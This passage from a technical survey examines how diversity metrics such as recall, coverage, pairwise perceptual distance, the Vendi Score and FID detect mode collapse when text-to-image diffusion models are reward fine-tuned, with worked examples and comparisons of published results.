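precision = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)), recall = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal the overlap between the two distributions. A larger λ reduces the penalty for kinds of image that the model makes too often, which raises precision and lowers recall.

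In the earlier example of the exponential tilt at β = 0.01, the four kinds have shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and the overlap with the base model is 0.61. At a precision of 1, recall is at most 0.39, and at a recall of 1, precision is at most 0.13. The full curve therefore shows the imbalance, but the maximum precision and maximum recall don't, since both are 1. Maximum recall depends only on whether the model makes each kind at all.

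Real images aren't already sorted into kinds, so Sajjadi and colleagues pool the reference and generated images, automatically sort their Inception features into 20 clusters, and compare how many images from each set fall into each cluster. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using five of the classes as the reference. A set missing one of those five classes and a set with one extra class had similar FIDs. Their precision-recall curves differed clearly, because the missing class lowered recall and the extra class lowered precision.

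### The nearest-neighbour version

Clustering has a weakness that matters for collapsed models. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, suggest that when many generated images crowd into a small region, they can form clusters of their own with no reference images in them. The method then reports low precision even though the images are good. Their alternative estimates the region of each set separately:

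1. Turn equal numbers of reference and generated images into feature vectors. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 of each and features from VGG-16, an image classifier.
2. Around every reference vector, draw a sphere just large enough to reach its kth nearest neighbour among the other reference vectors. They recommend k = 3.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one of these spheres.
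4. Draw spheres around the generated vectors in the same way. Recall is the share of reference images that lie inside at least one of them.

Larger values of k make the spheres bigger and raise both numbers, so results with different k are not comparable.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the method on StyleGAN, a face generator, by varying its truncation. Truncation keeps the generator's random inputs close to their average, which makes faces look better but more alike. With full truncation, precision was high and recall was zero. As they relaxed it, recall rose and precision fell, as a viewer would expect from the images. With the clustering method, both rose. This is good evidence that recall detects narrowing, although truncation restricts a generator's inputs, whereas reward fine-tuning changes the generator itself.

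They also found cases where recall revealed a loss of variety that FID missed. A generator of ImageNet categories had a good FID for lemons and broccoli but very low recall. Pictures of lemons vary little, so the generator could miss most of that variation without its FID getting much worse. FID could fail to reveal a collapse in the same way when a prompt has few natural variations.

Like the curve's end points, the single-number recall detects kinds that have disappeared but not kinds that have become rare. In a sample of 1,000 images at β = 0.01, about 644 are A and 32 are D. Each sphere around a D reaches the third-nearest D, so it covers roughly 3/32 of that kind's region, and the 32 spheres together cover the region about three times over. The 644 spheres around the As are smaller but also cover their region about three times over. Recall is therefore about the same for both kinds and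 does not reflect the drop in D's share from 25% to 3%.

A kind with only one to three images in the sample causes the opposite problem. The third-nearest neighbour of such an image belongs to a different kind, so its sphere extends across the gap between the two kinds and can include reference images unlike anything the model makes. Small samples make this more likely. In the DRIFT paper, Liu and colleagues use k = 10 and 40 images per prompt. If a developer calculated recall separately for each prompt with those settings, every kind with ten or fewer of the 40 images would have oversized spheres.

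### Density and coverage

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem et al., 2020) identifies several faults in nearest-neighbour precision and recall. Outliers distort both metrics, the spheres drawn around samples overestimate the regions the images occupy, two identical distributions score too low, and the metrics miss some kinds of image that the model fails to produce. The paper proposes replacing precision with density and recall with coverage.

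Density is the average number of reference spheres that contain each generated image, divided by k. An outlying reference image with a huge sphere adds only one to the count for each generated image inside it, whereas under precision every one of those images would count as realistic. Coverage is the share of reference images whose sphere contains at least one generated image. Because only reference images have spheres, a stray generated image cannot inflate coverage.

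Coverage also falls when a kind becomes rare. With k = 3, a reference image counts as uncovered if its three nearest neighbours in the two sets combined are all reference images. When both sets have the same size and distribution, each neighbour is equally likely to come from either set, so the chance that all three are reference images is 1/8. An unchanged model therefore scores about 0.88, not 1. In the example at β = 0.01, with 1,000 images per set, D has 250 reference images and 32 generated ones. The chance that all three neighbours are reference images is then (250/282)³, or 0.70, so 30% of D's reference images are covered. Over all four kinds, coverage is 0.68.

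The calculation assumes that images within each kind vary as much as before. Coverage is much worse at detecting a loss of variety when the images move closer to an average. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) varied the spread of a generated distribution from 0.2 to 1, where 1 equals the spread of the reference. Coverage stayed at 1 throughout, although the generated set was much less varied than the reference at 0.2. When the spread rose above 1, coverage dropped to 0.

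High-dimensional geometry can produce this pattern. If reference points come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each of d dimensions, and d is large, nearly all pairs are about √(2d) apart. The spheres around them therefore have radii close to that value. Generated points from a normal distribution with the same centre and standard deviation v are about √(d(1 + v²)) from each reference point. When v is below 1, this distance is less than √(2d), so the generated points fall inside nearly every reference sphere. Even a model that makes only the average image (v = 0) would have a coverage close to 1.

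Recall errs in the opposite direction and can exaggerate a loss of variety. The spheres around the generated points have radii of about v√(2d), which is less than the distance to the reference points whenever v is below 1. In this high-dimensional limit, even a slight narrowing sends recall from near 1 to 0. The change should be less abrupt for real images, because their features are correlated and behave as if they had fewer dimensions. Recall did change gradually in the truncation test. Still, low recall does not always mean that most of the variety is gone.

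Density had a large bias and scatter with 10,000 samples or fewer when *Probabilistic Precision and Recall* compared two identical bell-shaped distributions. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density also becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows very large. These problems matter less for detecting collapse, because density measures quality rather than diversity.

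Another proposal, α-precision and β-recall, replaces the many spheres with one that contains a chosen fraction of the points (*Position*, 2025). This works better when the points form a single cloud than when they form separate groups. With four equally common kinds of image, the sphere would be centred on their average, in the empty space between the groups.

### When the base model is the reference

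Recall against the base model's images shows whether a fine-tuned model can still make what the base model made. This is a better test for collapse than recall against photographs, whose range the base model may never have matched. But new kinds of image don't raise the score, even if users want them, because it only measures coverage of the base model's range.

In the DRIFT paper, Liu and colleagues applied CADS to two versions of Stable Diffusion and compared the results with the unmodified models. CADS is a sampling method that increases variety without training, by adding noise to the prompt's representation early in generation.

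| Model | Vendi Score | DreamSim diversity | Recall against base model | PickScore reward (normalized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, base | 94.1 | 0.751 | 1.00 | 0.297 |
| SD 1.5, CADS | 97.4 | 0.777 | 0.65 | 0.279 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, base | 81.2 | 0.649 | 1.00 | 0.288 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, CADS | 84.8 | 0.691 | 0.60 | 0.274 |

Both measures that need no reference show an increase in variety, while recall alone would suggest that more than a third of the variety was lost. Some of the drop in recall may be sampling noise. The base models have a recall of exactly 1 and an FID of exactly 0, which indicates that the calculation compared their images with themselves. A fresh batch from the same model would probably have a recall below 1, but the paper doesn't give that figure.

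The slightly lower reward suggests that some of the new images fit their prompts less well or look worse. Recall can't show whether this is true, because generated images outside the reference set's range don't affect it, whatever their quality. Precision against the base model wouldn't help either, since all such images count as errors.

Matching the base model's range is also a modest goal. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) compared pretrained generators with held-out real images from several standard collections, and the generated images had lower Vendi Scores in every setting. A fine-tuned model with perfect recall against its base model would have the same shortfall in diversity.

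### The average distance between images

Pairwise perceptual diversity needs no reference set. A developer generates several images from the same prompt with different seeds and averages the distances between all pairs. Liu and colleagues use 40 images per prompt, which gives 780 pairs, and average the results over 40 prompts. The result depends heavily on the distance metric.

LPIPS compares two images position by position, using the responses of several layers of an image classifier. It is mostly sensitive to colour and texture. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried such features for precision and recall and found that VGG-16's later features worked considerably better. They suspect that the earlier layers put too much weight on exact spatial arrangement. Two pictures of the same dog in the same pose can therefore have a large LPIPS distance if the dog is in a different part of the frame.

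DreamSim combines features from CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, and adjusts them to match people's judgements of which images look alike. It responds to layout, pose and content as well as colour, so it is closer to what a user means by a different picture. CLIP and DINO features also work on their own, usually with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two measures rank models the same way.

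The DRIFT paper squares the distance, so the average over all pairs equals twice the total variance of the features. Moving every feature vector by the same amount leaves this average unchanged, so a pure shift in style does not look like a change in variety. Small samples make the average noisier but do not bias it, which suits per-prompt measurements with a few dozen images.

Total variance doesn't measure how the images are distributed. A model that makes two very different pictures over and over can have the same average distance between images as one that makes a wide range of moderately different pictures.

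### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the effective number of kinds from ecology, where it measures the diversity of species. Images have no species, so the method starts from a similarity function that gives 1 for identical images and 0 for completely different ones. For n images, the similarities fill an n × n matrix K. The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the role of the species' shares:

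Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two images with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the images have nothing in common, 1.75 if s = 0.5, 1.22 if s = 0.9 and 1 if they are identical. For n images, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to n if they have nothing in common.

The Vendi Score stays sensitive to the number of kinds of image even when a model makes many. Suppose the kinds are equally common, images of the same kind are identical, and images of different kinds are at distance 1. With m kinds, two randomly chosen images match with probability 1/m, so the mean pairwise distance is 1 − 1/m, which barely changes once m is large, while the Vendi Score is m.

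| Number of equal kinds | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

When a model goes from producing ten kinds of image to five, the mean distance falls by 11% and the Vendi Score by half. A developer who watches only the mean distance could mistake the loss for noise. In this idealized case, 1/(1 − mean distance) gives the number of kinds, since 1/(1 − 0.9) is 10 and 1/(1 − 0.8) is 5. This conversion is less exact for real images, which are rarely either identical or completely different. The Rényi Kernel Entropy (RKE) score, a related score that Farnia and colleagues also use, applies the same idea to squared similarities.

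The Vendi Score can also differ between sets of images that have the same mean distance. Suppose a prompt allows two kinds of lighting and two kinds of framing, and the similarity of two images is 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. One model makes only morning close-ups and evening wide shots, in equal numbers. Another makes all four combinations in equal numbers. The mean distance is 0.5 for both, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first model and 2.83 for the second. Friedman and Dieng make the same point with shapes and colours. A fine-tuned model would lose variety in this way if it always gave each subject its own fixed background.

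The next table applies all these measures to the four kinds from the exponential tilt. It assumes samples of 1,000 images, very little variation within a kind, and spheres that fully cover every kind present.

| Fine-tuned model | Precision | Recall | Coverage (k = 3) | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| β = 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 3.90 |
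| β = 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 2.58 |
| β = 0.002 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.04 |
| Only A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.01, the mean distance and the Vendi Score have each fallen by about a third, while recall has not changed. With so few kinds of image, the mean distance works about as well as the Vendi Score. At β = 0.002, a typical sample contains 993 As and 7 Bs, but B still counts as fully present when recall is calculated.

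### One prompt or many

Variety within a prompt and differences between prompts both raise the Vendi Score of a pooled set, so the score can rise even when the images for each prompt become more alike. Stein and colleagues found this with DiT, a diffusion model that generates images of ImageNet categories. Stronger guidance made the images within each category visibly more alike and lowered the Vendi Score for single categories under every encoder, but the score for all categories together rose under almost every encoder.

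For example, suppose ten prompts each produce four equally common kinds of image. At first, two kinds have a similarity of 0.6 if they come from the same prompt and 0.5 if they come from different prompts. The Vendi Score is 2.6 for each prompt and 11.3 for all the images pooled together. If similarity then rises to 0.8 within each prompt and falls to 0.2 between prompts, the score for each prompt drops to 1.8, but the pooled score rises to 15.6.

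Pooling affects the published results on reward fine-tuning too. The base model has a Vendi Score of 79 in the DRIFT paper's evaluation, which used 40 images for each of 40 prompts. The 40 images for a single prompt cannot score above 40, so the calculation must have combined images from different prompts. The paper's DreamSim diversity is measured within each prompt and then averaged.

This may be one reason the metrics rank models differently by variety. Liu and colleagues compare two other fine-tuning methods, GARDO and Nabla-GFlowNet, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the reward. GARDO scores slightly higher on DreamSim diversity (0.467 against 0.459) and CLIP diversity (0.145 against 0.136), but Nabla-GFlowNet scores clearly higher on the Vendi Score (55.9 against 48.8) and recall (0.34 against 0.26). The DreamSim gap is about the size of the reported standard deviations, while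 the gaps in the Vendi Score and recall are many times larger than theirs.

Calculating every metric separately for each prompt would avoid the confusion, but the nearest-neighbour metrics need more images than most evaluations generate. Stein and colleagues had 100 images for each ImageNet category, which they considered too few to estimate recall and coverage robustly. They used the Vendi Score to measure variety within categories.

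### Small samples

The Vendi Score also depends on sample size. It cannot exceed the number of images, and a small sample tends to miss rare kinds and make the common ones seem more unevenly distributed than they are. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the score never decreases as the sample grows. In their tests on ImageNet, COCO and the face collection FFHQ, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, about the most for which they could calculate it exactly.

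For separate kinds, a classical result from statistics shows that entropy measured from n images of r kinds comes out too low by about (r − 1)/(2n). Ten equally common kinds therefore give a Vendi Score of about 8.9 with 40 images and about 9.96 with 1,000. Five give about 4.8 with 40 images.

Comparing models at the same sample size removes most of the error but not all of it. If a model goes from ten kinds to five, a developer with 40 images per prompt would measure a fall from 8.9 to 4.8, which is 47% instead of 50%. The bias lowers the more varied model's score more, so small samples understate a collapse. The understatement grows with the number of kinds, because a developer cannot tell a model with 1,000 kinds from one with 500 using only 40 images.

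### Broken images

Noisy or distorted images can raise diversity metrics. Suppose a collapsed model makes 36 near-identical images and 4 broken ones, each unlike anything else. Of the 780 pairs, 150 include a broken image, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.19 instead of 0. The Vendi Score rises from 1 to 1.59. If the number of broken images increases during training, either metric could rise even if the usable images don't change.

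Liu and colleagues warn that noisy or low-quality images can produce disproportionately large diversity values, and an early version of DRIFT capped its diversity signal for this reason. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality. Precision can serve as that measure here, since it drops to 0.9 if the broken images lie outside the reference spheres. The drop shows that part of the apparent variety comes from images unlike the reference set. But four good images in a new style would lower precision just as much, so someone still has to look at the images.

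Reference-based variety metrics are less prone to this fault. A broken image far from all reference images adds nothing to coverage, but it can add to recall if its sphere is large enough to reach some of those images.

### What counts as a different image

Every metric in this family uses an encoder to measure how much images differ, so the result depends on which encoder is used. Stein and colleagues found that CLIP, unlike DINOv2, concentrates on a few main objects or facial features. If fine-tuning gives every picture of a dog the same background and camera angle but leaves the breeds varied, CLIP diversity may fall less than DINOv2 diversity. Liu and colleagues chose DreamSim over the image generator's own compressed representation because that representation may miss differences that matter to viewers.

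Recommendations differ on which encoder to use for unusual images. Naeem and colleagues argue that an untrained network with random weights works better than one trained on ImageNet for images very different from ImageNet photographs. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2, which was not available when Naeem and colleagues wrote. Neither study tested the stylized pictures that preference rewards often favour.

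The Vendi Score also requires choosing a similarity function. Farnia and colleagues use a Gaussian function of the distance between DINOv2 features. The width of the Gaussian sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. A very narrow Gaussian makes almost every image count as unique, which pushes the score towards the number of images, while a very wide one pushes it towards 1. Two Vendi Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same encoder, similarity function and sample size.

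### Agreement with people's judgements of variety

Human judgement enters most of these metrics indirectly. LPIPS agrees well with people's ratings of corrupted images, and DreamSim was trained partly on human judgements of similarity. Both measure the distance between individual images, and even if that distance matches people's judgements, its average over a set may not match how diverse they find the set. When a model goes from ten kinds of image to five, the mean distance suggests a slight loss of diversity, while the Vendi Score suggests a halving. Ratings of pairs can't show which is closer to what viewers would see.

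The large study by Stein and colleagues does not fill this gap, because its participants judged whether single images were real. It does show that the labels on these metrics oversimplify what they measure. High precision did not consistently correspond to images that people took for real, even with encoders whose Fréchet distance matched human judgement well, and recall measured more than diversity. The study's support for the Vendi Score within categories comes from the researchers' own inspection of sample images, not from a panel.

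Jena and colleagues asked people about variety when they compared sets of nine images, but the study compared only two sampling methods, too few to show which metric best matches human judgement. A proper test would need sets from many models, with variety and quality rated separately.

Stein and colleagues object to a study of realism in which people rated whole sets of images, because participants could base their answer on a single image. A test of variety has to deal with the same problem, since one odd picture among eight near-copies might determine a participant's answer.

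## What happens to the metrics as the reward rises?

Diversity metrics usually fall during reward fine-tuning, often by half or more, while the distance from the base model grows. The metrics are less consistent on how much diversity is lost and on which of two fine-tuned models has lost more.

### Comparing models at the same reward

A method that learns slowly can seem to preserve variety because its model has changed little, and methods differ a lot in how fast they learn. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 2 with DDPO and with their own variant, LOOP. DDPO learns from one image per prompt at each update, while LOOP samples up to four and compares each image's reward with the average of the others. On held-out prompts, the DDPO model reached an aesthetic score of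 6.68 and the LOOP model 7.71. On a test of whether objects have the colours named in the prompt, the base model scored 0.51, the DDPO model 0.68 and the LOOP model 0.79. If the LOOP model's images were more alike, the cause could be the algorithm or just the higher reward it reached.

Neither algorithm used a KL penalty. Gupta and colleagues left it out partly because earlier work had found that it made no difference to final performance. But performance here means reward, and a penalty can change the distribution of images without changing the reward. They also present qualitative results on how reward trades off against diversity.

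Passaro and colleagues compared other metrics at a fixed reward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, measured the task score on test prompts every ten training steps, and kept the first checkpoint that reached a chosen score, such as 0.95 on GenEval. Their main baseline was RAM, which trains the generator on its own images, pushing it towards images that score above the group average and away from the rest. They ran each RAM setting with three random seeds, and a setting qualified only if all three runs reached the chosen score.

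The comparison uses one checkpoint for each of the other methods. These include AWM and DiffusionNFT, as well as Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to flow models (close relatives of diffusion models), and RSM, which works from reward values without computing gradients. The table shows results at a GenEval score of about 0.95. The general prompts come from DrawBench, and FID is the per-prompt distance from the base model.

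| Model | DreamSim diversity, GenEval prompts | DreamSim diversity, general prompts | FID, GenEval prompts | FID, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.302 | 0.274 | – | – |
| RAM, β = 3 | 0.184 | 0.214 | 113 | 122 |
| RAM, β = 1 | 0.163 | 0.193 | 133 | 145 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.155 | 0.189 | 114 | 126 |
| RSM | 0.142 | 0.183 | 133 | 154 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.109 | 0.143 | 144 | 159 |
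| DiffusionNFT, several rewards | 0.102 | 0.106 | 145 | 175 |
| AWM | 0.095 | 0.132 | 159 | 184 |

The base model scores only 0.63 on GenEval, so all the fine-tuned models have gained much reward. On GenEval prompts, they have lost between 39% and 69% of the base model's diversity. Small differences between them mean little, because the standard deviation between the three RAM runs at β = 1 was 0.021. Flow-GRPO is well within one standard deviation of RAM, but AWM is more than three below it.

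A stronger KL penalty helped only up to a point. (RAM's β multiplies a simplified penalty, so its values are not comparable with those in the earlier examples.) Raising β from 1 to 3 lowered the FID from 133 to 113 at the same GenEval score. Diversity rose from 0.163 to 0.184, but this was no more than the variation between runs. At β = 4, the GenEval score peaked between steps 170 and 240 in every run and then declined, and not all three runs reached 0.95. Comparing models at the same score therefore excludes heavily penalized models that never reach it.

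Training on more rewards didn't preserve diversity either. The second version of DiffusionNFT was also trained on PickScore and related preference rewards. It was no more diverse than the version trained on GenEval alone, and on general prompts it was clearly less diverse. Passaro and colleagues sampled it at a guidance scale of 1.0, as its developers prescribe, and the other models at 4.5. Weaker guidance usually makes images more varied, so this difference is unlikely to explain the result.

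The task requires some loss of variety. One of the prompts asks for a zebra to the right of a fire hydrant, and a model that stops putting the zebra on the left makes more similar images without harming the user. But the task doesn't require losses as large as those in the table. Passaro and colleagues also trained versions of RAM with an added reward for variety or for closeness to the base model, and two of these reached 0.96 on GenEval with diversities of 0.225 and 0.196. The first was trained on a closely related diversity measure, so the second is the safer guide to how much diversity a model can keep at that score. It lost about 35% of its diversity, roughly half as much as AWM lost at 0.95.

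### Training prompts and general prompts

A model's measured loss of variety depends heavily on the prompts used to measure it. Passaro and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model to render requested text legibly, with optical character recognition (OCR) as the reward. The next table compares the share of DreamSim diversity lost on prompts for the training task and on general prompts.

| Model | Training reward | Loss on task prompts | Loss on general prompts |
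|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, β = 2 | OCR | 50% | 11% |
| RAM, β = 2 | GenEval | 44% | 24% |
| Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 49% | 31% |
| DiffusionNFT | GenEval | 64% | 48% |
| AWM | GenEval | 69% | 52% |
| DiffusionNFT | GenEval and preference rewards | 66% | 61% |

In the OCR runs, diversity fell from 0.258 to 0.128 on OCR prompts but only from 0.274 to 0.245 on general ones. A developer who tested only on general prompts would miss most of the loss. The loss carried over to general prompts most in the model that also trained on preference rewards, probably because a preference reward can favour a certain look for any prompt, whereas an OCR reward concerns the lettering.

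Adding more prompts of the same kind makes little difference to the measured loss of diversity. In the DRIFT paper, Liu and colleagues evaluated GRPO on 40 prompts and later on larger sets. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the loss of DreamSim diversity was 49% on 40 prompts and 45% on 100. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it was 42% on 40 prompts and 44% on 200. A test set therefore needs different kinds of prompt, including those used in training, more than it needs a large number of prompts.

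The OCR runs also show that a model can get worse on general prompts without losing much variety. All the models in the next table reached an OCR score of 0.96 except the base model, which scored 0.59.

| Model | DreamSim diversity, general prompts | FID, general prompts | ImageReward, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.274 | – | 0.86 |
| RAM, β = 4 | 0.249 | 101 | 0.92 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 0.245 | 131 | 0.71 |

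Diversity was nearly the same at both penalty strengths, but the model with the weaker penalty moved much further from the base model, and its ImageReward score fell below the base model's. On OCR prompts the drop was larger, from 1.00 to 0.55. ImageReward is only a proxy for human preference, but it was not used in this training, so the drop is a plausible sign of overoptimization. On general prompts, FID, unlike diversity, reflected the difference between these models.

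The size of the diversity loss on OCR prompts also depends on the encoder. Passaro and colleagues measured diversity separately with the OpenCLIP and DINO parts of DreamSim, and the figures above all use OpenCLIP. For the OCR runs at β = 2, the loss on OCR prompts was 50% with OpenCLIP but only 19% with DINO. For the GenEval runs at β = 1, the losses were similar, at 46% and 44%.

Correct spelling may explain part of the 50% loss. OpenCLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so it may respond to the words written in an image. When all 64 images for a prompt carry the same correctly spelled sign, their OpenCLIP features could become more alike even if the signs stand in different streets. But spelling explains at most about half of the loss, because RAM reached the same OCR score at β = 5 with a loss of 26%.

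### How quickly diversity falls

Passaro and colleagues measured RAM at β = 1 every 30 steps during its GenEval training. In the first 30 steps, DreamSim diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179 on GenEval prompts and from 0.274 to 0.186 on general prompts. From step 60 on, it stayed between 0.155 and 0.168 on GenEval prompts and between 0.174 and 0.201 on general prompts.

The three runs took 100, 160 and 210 steps to reach 0.95 on GenEval, and their average diversity at that point was 0.163. Almost 90% of the loss of diversity had therefore occurred by step 30. RAM generates 1,152 images per step but updates the weights only once, so 30 updates removed about 40% of the base model's diversity.

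ImageReward, which predicts human preference, rose from 0.84 to 1.12 on GenEval prompts over the same 30 steps, and later levelled off at about 1.2. Diversity thus fell fastest while ImageReward rose fastest. A developer who tracked only ImageReward would have seen steady improvement. The measurements are 30 steps apart, which is too far apart to tell whether diversity or ImageReward began to change first.

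How sudden such a decline looks depends on the algorithm. RAM reportedly needs about one fiftieth as many steps as Flow-GRPO to reach the same reward. If diversity tracks the reward, a loss that takes RAM 30 steps could take Flow-GRPO well over a thousand and look gradual. The steady shrinking that Liu and colleagues plotted for GRPO is consistent with this. Plotting diversity against reward instead of steps makes such runs easier to compare.

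The levelling off after step 60 is harder to explain, because the exponential tilt predicts that variety keeps falling as long as optimization pressure increases. It may happen because many different images can meet all of GenEval's requirements. Once every image in a group has the same score, none is above or below the average, so the prompt no longer pushes the model. A preference reward such as PickScore almost always scores one image slightly above another, so the pressure can continue. Preference rewards may therefore not produce the same plateau, but Passaro and colleagues tracked diversity over time only for GenEval.

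After the plateau begins, diversity is a poor indicator of how far the optimization has gone. With β = 2, the runs reached a GenEval score of 0.95 after 143 steps on average and 0.96 after 210. Diversity was 0.170 at the first point and 0.174 at the second, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. FID rose slightly, from 117 to 120, but the distance in DINOv2 features did not rise. Matching the reward precisely therefore matters most early in a run, when a few dozen steps can change diversity by a third or more.

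A single run can be misleading even at matched reward. At β = 1, the standard deviation of FID between seeds was 16 on GenEval prompts, compared with about 2 to 3 at β = 2 and β = 3. In the OCR task, the seeds varied several times as much at β = 2 as at β = 4 or 5. Two lightly penalized runs with the same settings could therefore drift by very different amounts, and the single checkpoints of Flow-GRPO, AWM and the others may not be typical.

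### Several metrics on the same models

The DRIFT experiments provide the broadest comparison of metrics. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both generators with each of two preference rewards, PickScore and HPSv2, using seven methods for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and six for version 3.5. In all 26 cases, DreamSim diversity, CLIP diversity, recall and the Vendi Score were lower than for the base model. The next table gives some PickScore results on the larger prompt sets, with recall and FID measured against the base model's images.

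| Model | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall | Vendi Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, base | 0.751 | 0.275 | 1.00 | 94.1 | 0 |
| SD 1.5, GRPO | 0.414 | 0.135 | 0.22 | 43.7 | 23.7 |
| SD 1.5, GRPO with KL penalty | 0.472 | 0.139 | 0.34 | 55.0 | 18.1 |
| SD 1.5, DRIFT | 0.627 | 0.195 | 0.34 | 56.5 | 22.1 |
| SD 3.5, base | 0.649 | 0.214 | 1.00 | 81.2 | 0 |
| SD 3.5, GRPO | 0.361 | 0.102 | 0.08 | 36.8 | 47.3 |
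| SD 3.5, GRPO with KL penalty | 0.394 | 0.112 | 0.12 | 40.2 | 42.4 |
| SD 3.5, Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.447 | 0.122 | 0.15 | 49.7 | 31.5 |
| SD 3.5, DRIFT | 0.459 | 0.134 | 0.18 | 50.2 | 36.3 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the paper gives GRPO and DDPO the same CLIP diversity and recall to four decimal places, so it may list one method's figures for both by mistake. GRPO's recall on the original 40 prompts was 0.20, close to the 0.22 in the table.

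Under GRPO, the three metrics that use no reference set fell by almost the same percentage for both generators: DreamSim diversity by about 45%, CLIP diversity by about 50% and the Vendi Score by about 55%. Recall and FID, which compare the images with the base model's, were worse for the newer generator. Its recall fell to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for the older one, and its FID was twice as high. So the two models lost a similar share of their variety, but the newer one also moved further from its starting point. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this difference, because the newer generator's evaluation used twice as many prompts and should have the lower noise floor. However, the newer model gained somewhat more reward and the two trained on different prompts, so the comparison is only weak evidence about which generator is more prone to drift.

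A KL penalty affects recall most. In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 at nearly equal normalized PickScore reward (0.81 with the penalty, 0.80 without), adding the penalty to GRPO raised DreamSim diversity, CLIP diversity and the Vendi Score by 9% to 10% each and lowered FID by 10%. It raised recall by 45%, though only from 0.08 to 0.12. The penalty discourages the model from moving away from the base model, so it should help most on recall, which measures how much of the base model's range remains. Judging the penalty by recall alone would therefore overestimate how much variety it preserved within each prompt.

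Diversity metrics and FID can rank methods differently, as DRIFT's results show. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, DRIFT scored higher than GRPO with a KL penalty on all four diversity metrics, by a third on DreamSim diversity and only slightly on recall, but its FID was worse, at 22.1 against 18.1. In all four combinations of generator and reward, DRIFT beat at least one other method on every diversity metric but had a worse FID than that method.

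On the older generator, DRIFT's FID was on average 3.7% worse than that of the other fine-tuning methods with PickScore and 2.3% worse with HPSv2. On the newer generator, it was 5.3% and 8.8% better, respectively. The differences on the older generator are small compared with the noise, since the standard deviation of a single FID was often around 5%. The 4-point gap between DRIFT and penalized GRPO is about four standard deviations, so it is much less likely to be noise.

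It is less clear whether the extra distance comes from DRIFT's variety or from its higher reward. Liu and colleagues define their diversity gains at matched reward and their reward gains at matched diversity. One checkpoint can't meet both conditions when both gains are large, so the rewards and diversities reported for DRIFT appear to come from different checkpoints. It is unclear which of these the FID describes. If it describes the checkpoint with the higher reward, any method that reached that reward would have some of the extra distance.

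Passaro and colleagues compare models at matched reward. Among the five single-checkpoint models in the first table, the higher a model's FID from the base model on GenEval prompts, the lower its diversity. The distance in DINOv2 features gives the same order, except that AWM and the second version of DiffusionNFT swap places. But at a GenEval score of 0.95, the version of RAM with an added diversity reward had almost the same FID as Flow-GRPO (about 115 and 114), while its diversity was 0.218, compared with 0.155 for Flow-GRPO. Distance from the base model therefore seems to track lost diversity when models are trained only on the task reward, but not reliably when they are also trained to preserve diversity.

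### Which metrics move first

The published curves are too coarse to show the order in which the metrics begin to change, but it can be predicted from their formulas. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks every image's deviation from the average image for its prompt to a fraction s of its original size. The mean squared distance between pairs of images then shrinks to s² of its original value. The Fréchet distance from the base model grows to (1 − s)² times the total variance, where the total variance is the distance it would reach if the model made only the average image.

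| Loss of mean squared pairwise distance | Fréchet distance, as a share of its value at total collapse |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 100% | 100% |

When a fifth of the variety is gone, the Fréchet distance has risen by only about 1% of the amount it would rise at total collapse, and the noise floor could easily hide so small a change. If the distribution only narrows, the pairwise distance should therefore show it much earlier than FID. Recall may react earlier still, because it exaggerates a slight narrowing in high-dimensional features. The DRIFT results fit this, since recall had the largest proportional loss in all 26 cases. However, part of that loss may be an artefact, because the base model's recall of exactly 1 was inflated.

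A change in style alone raises FID but not the pairwise distance. In real runs, the style changes and the images also lose variety, so which metric moves first depends on which change happens faster.

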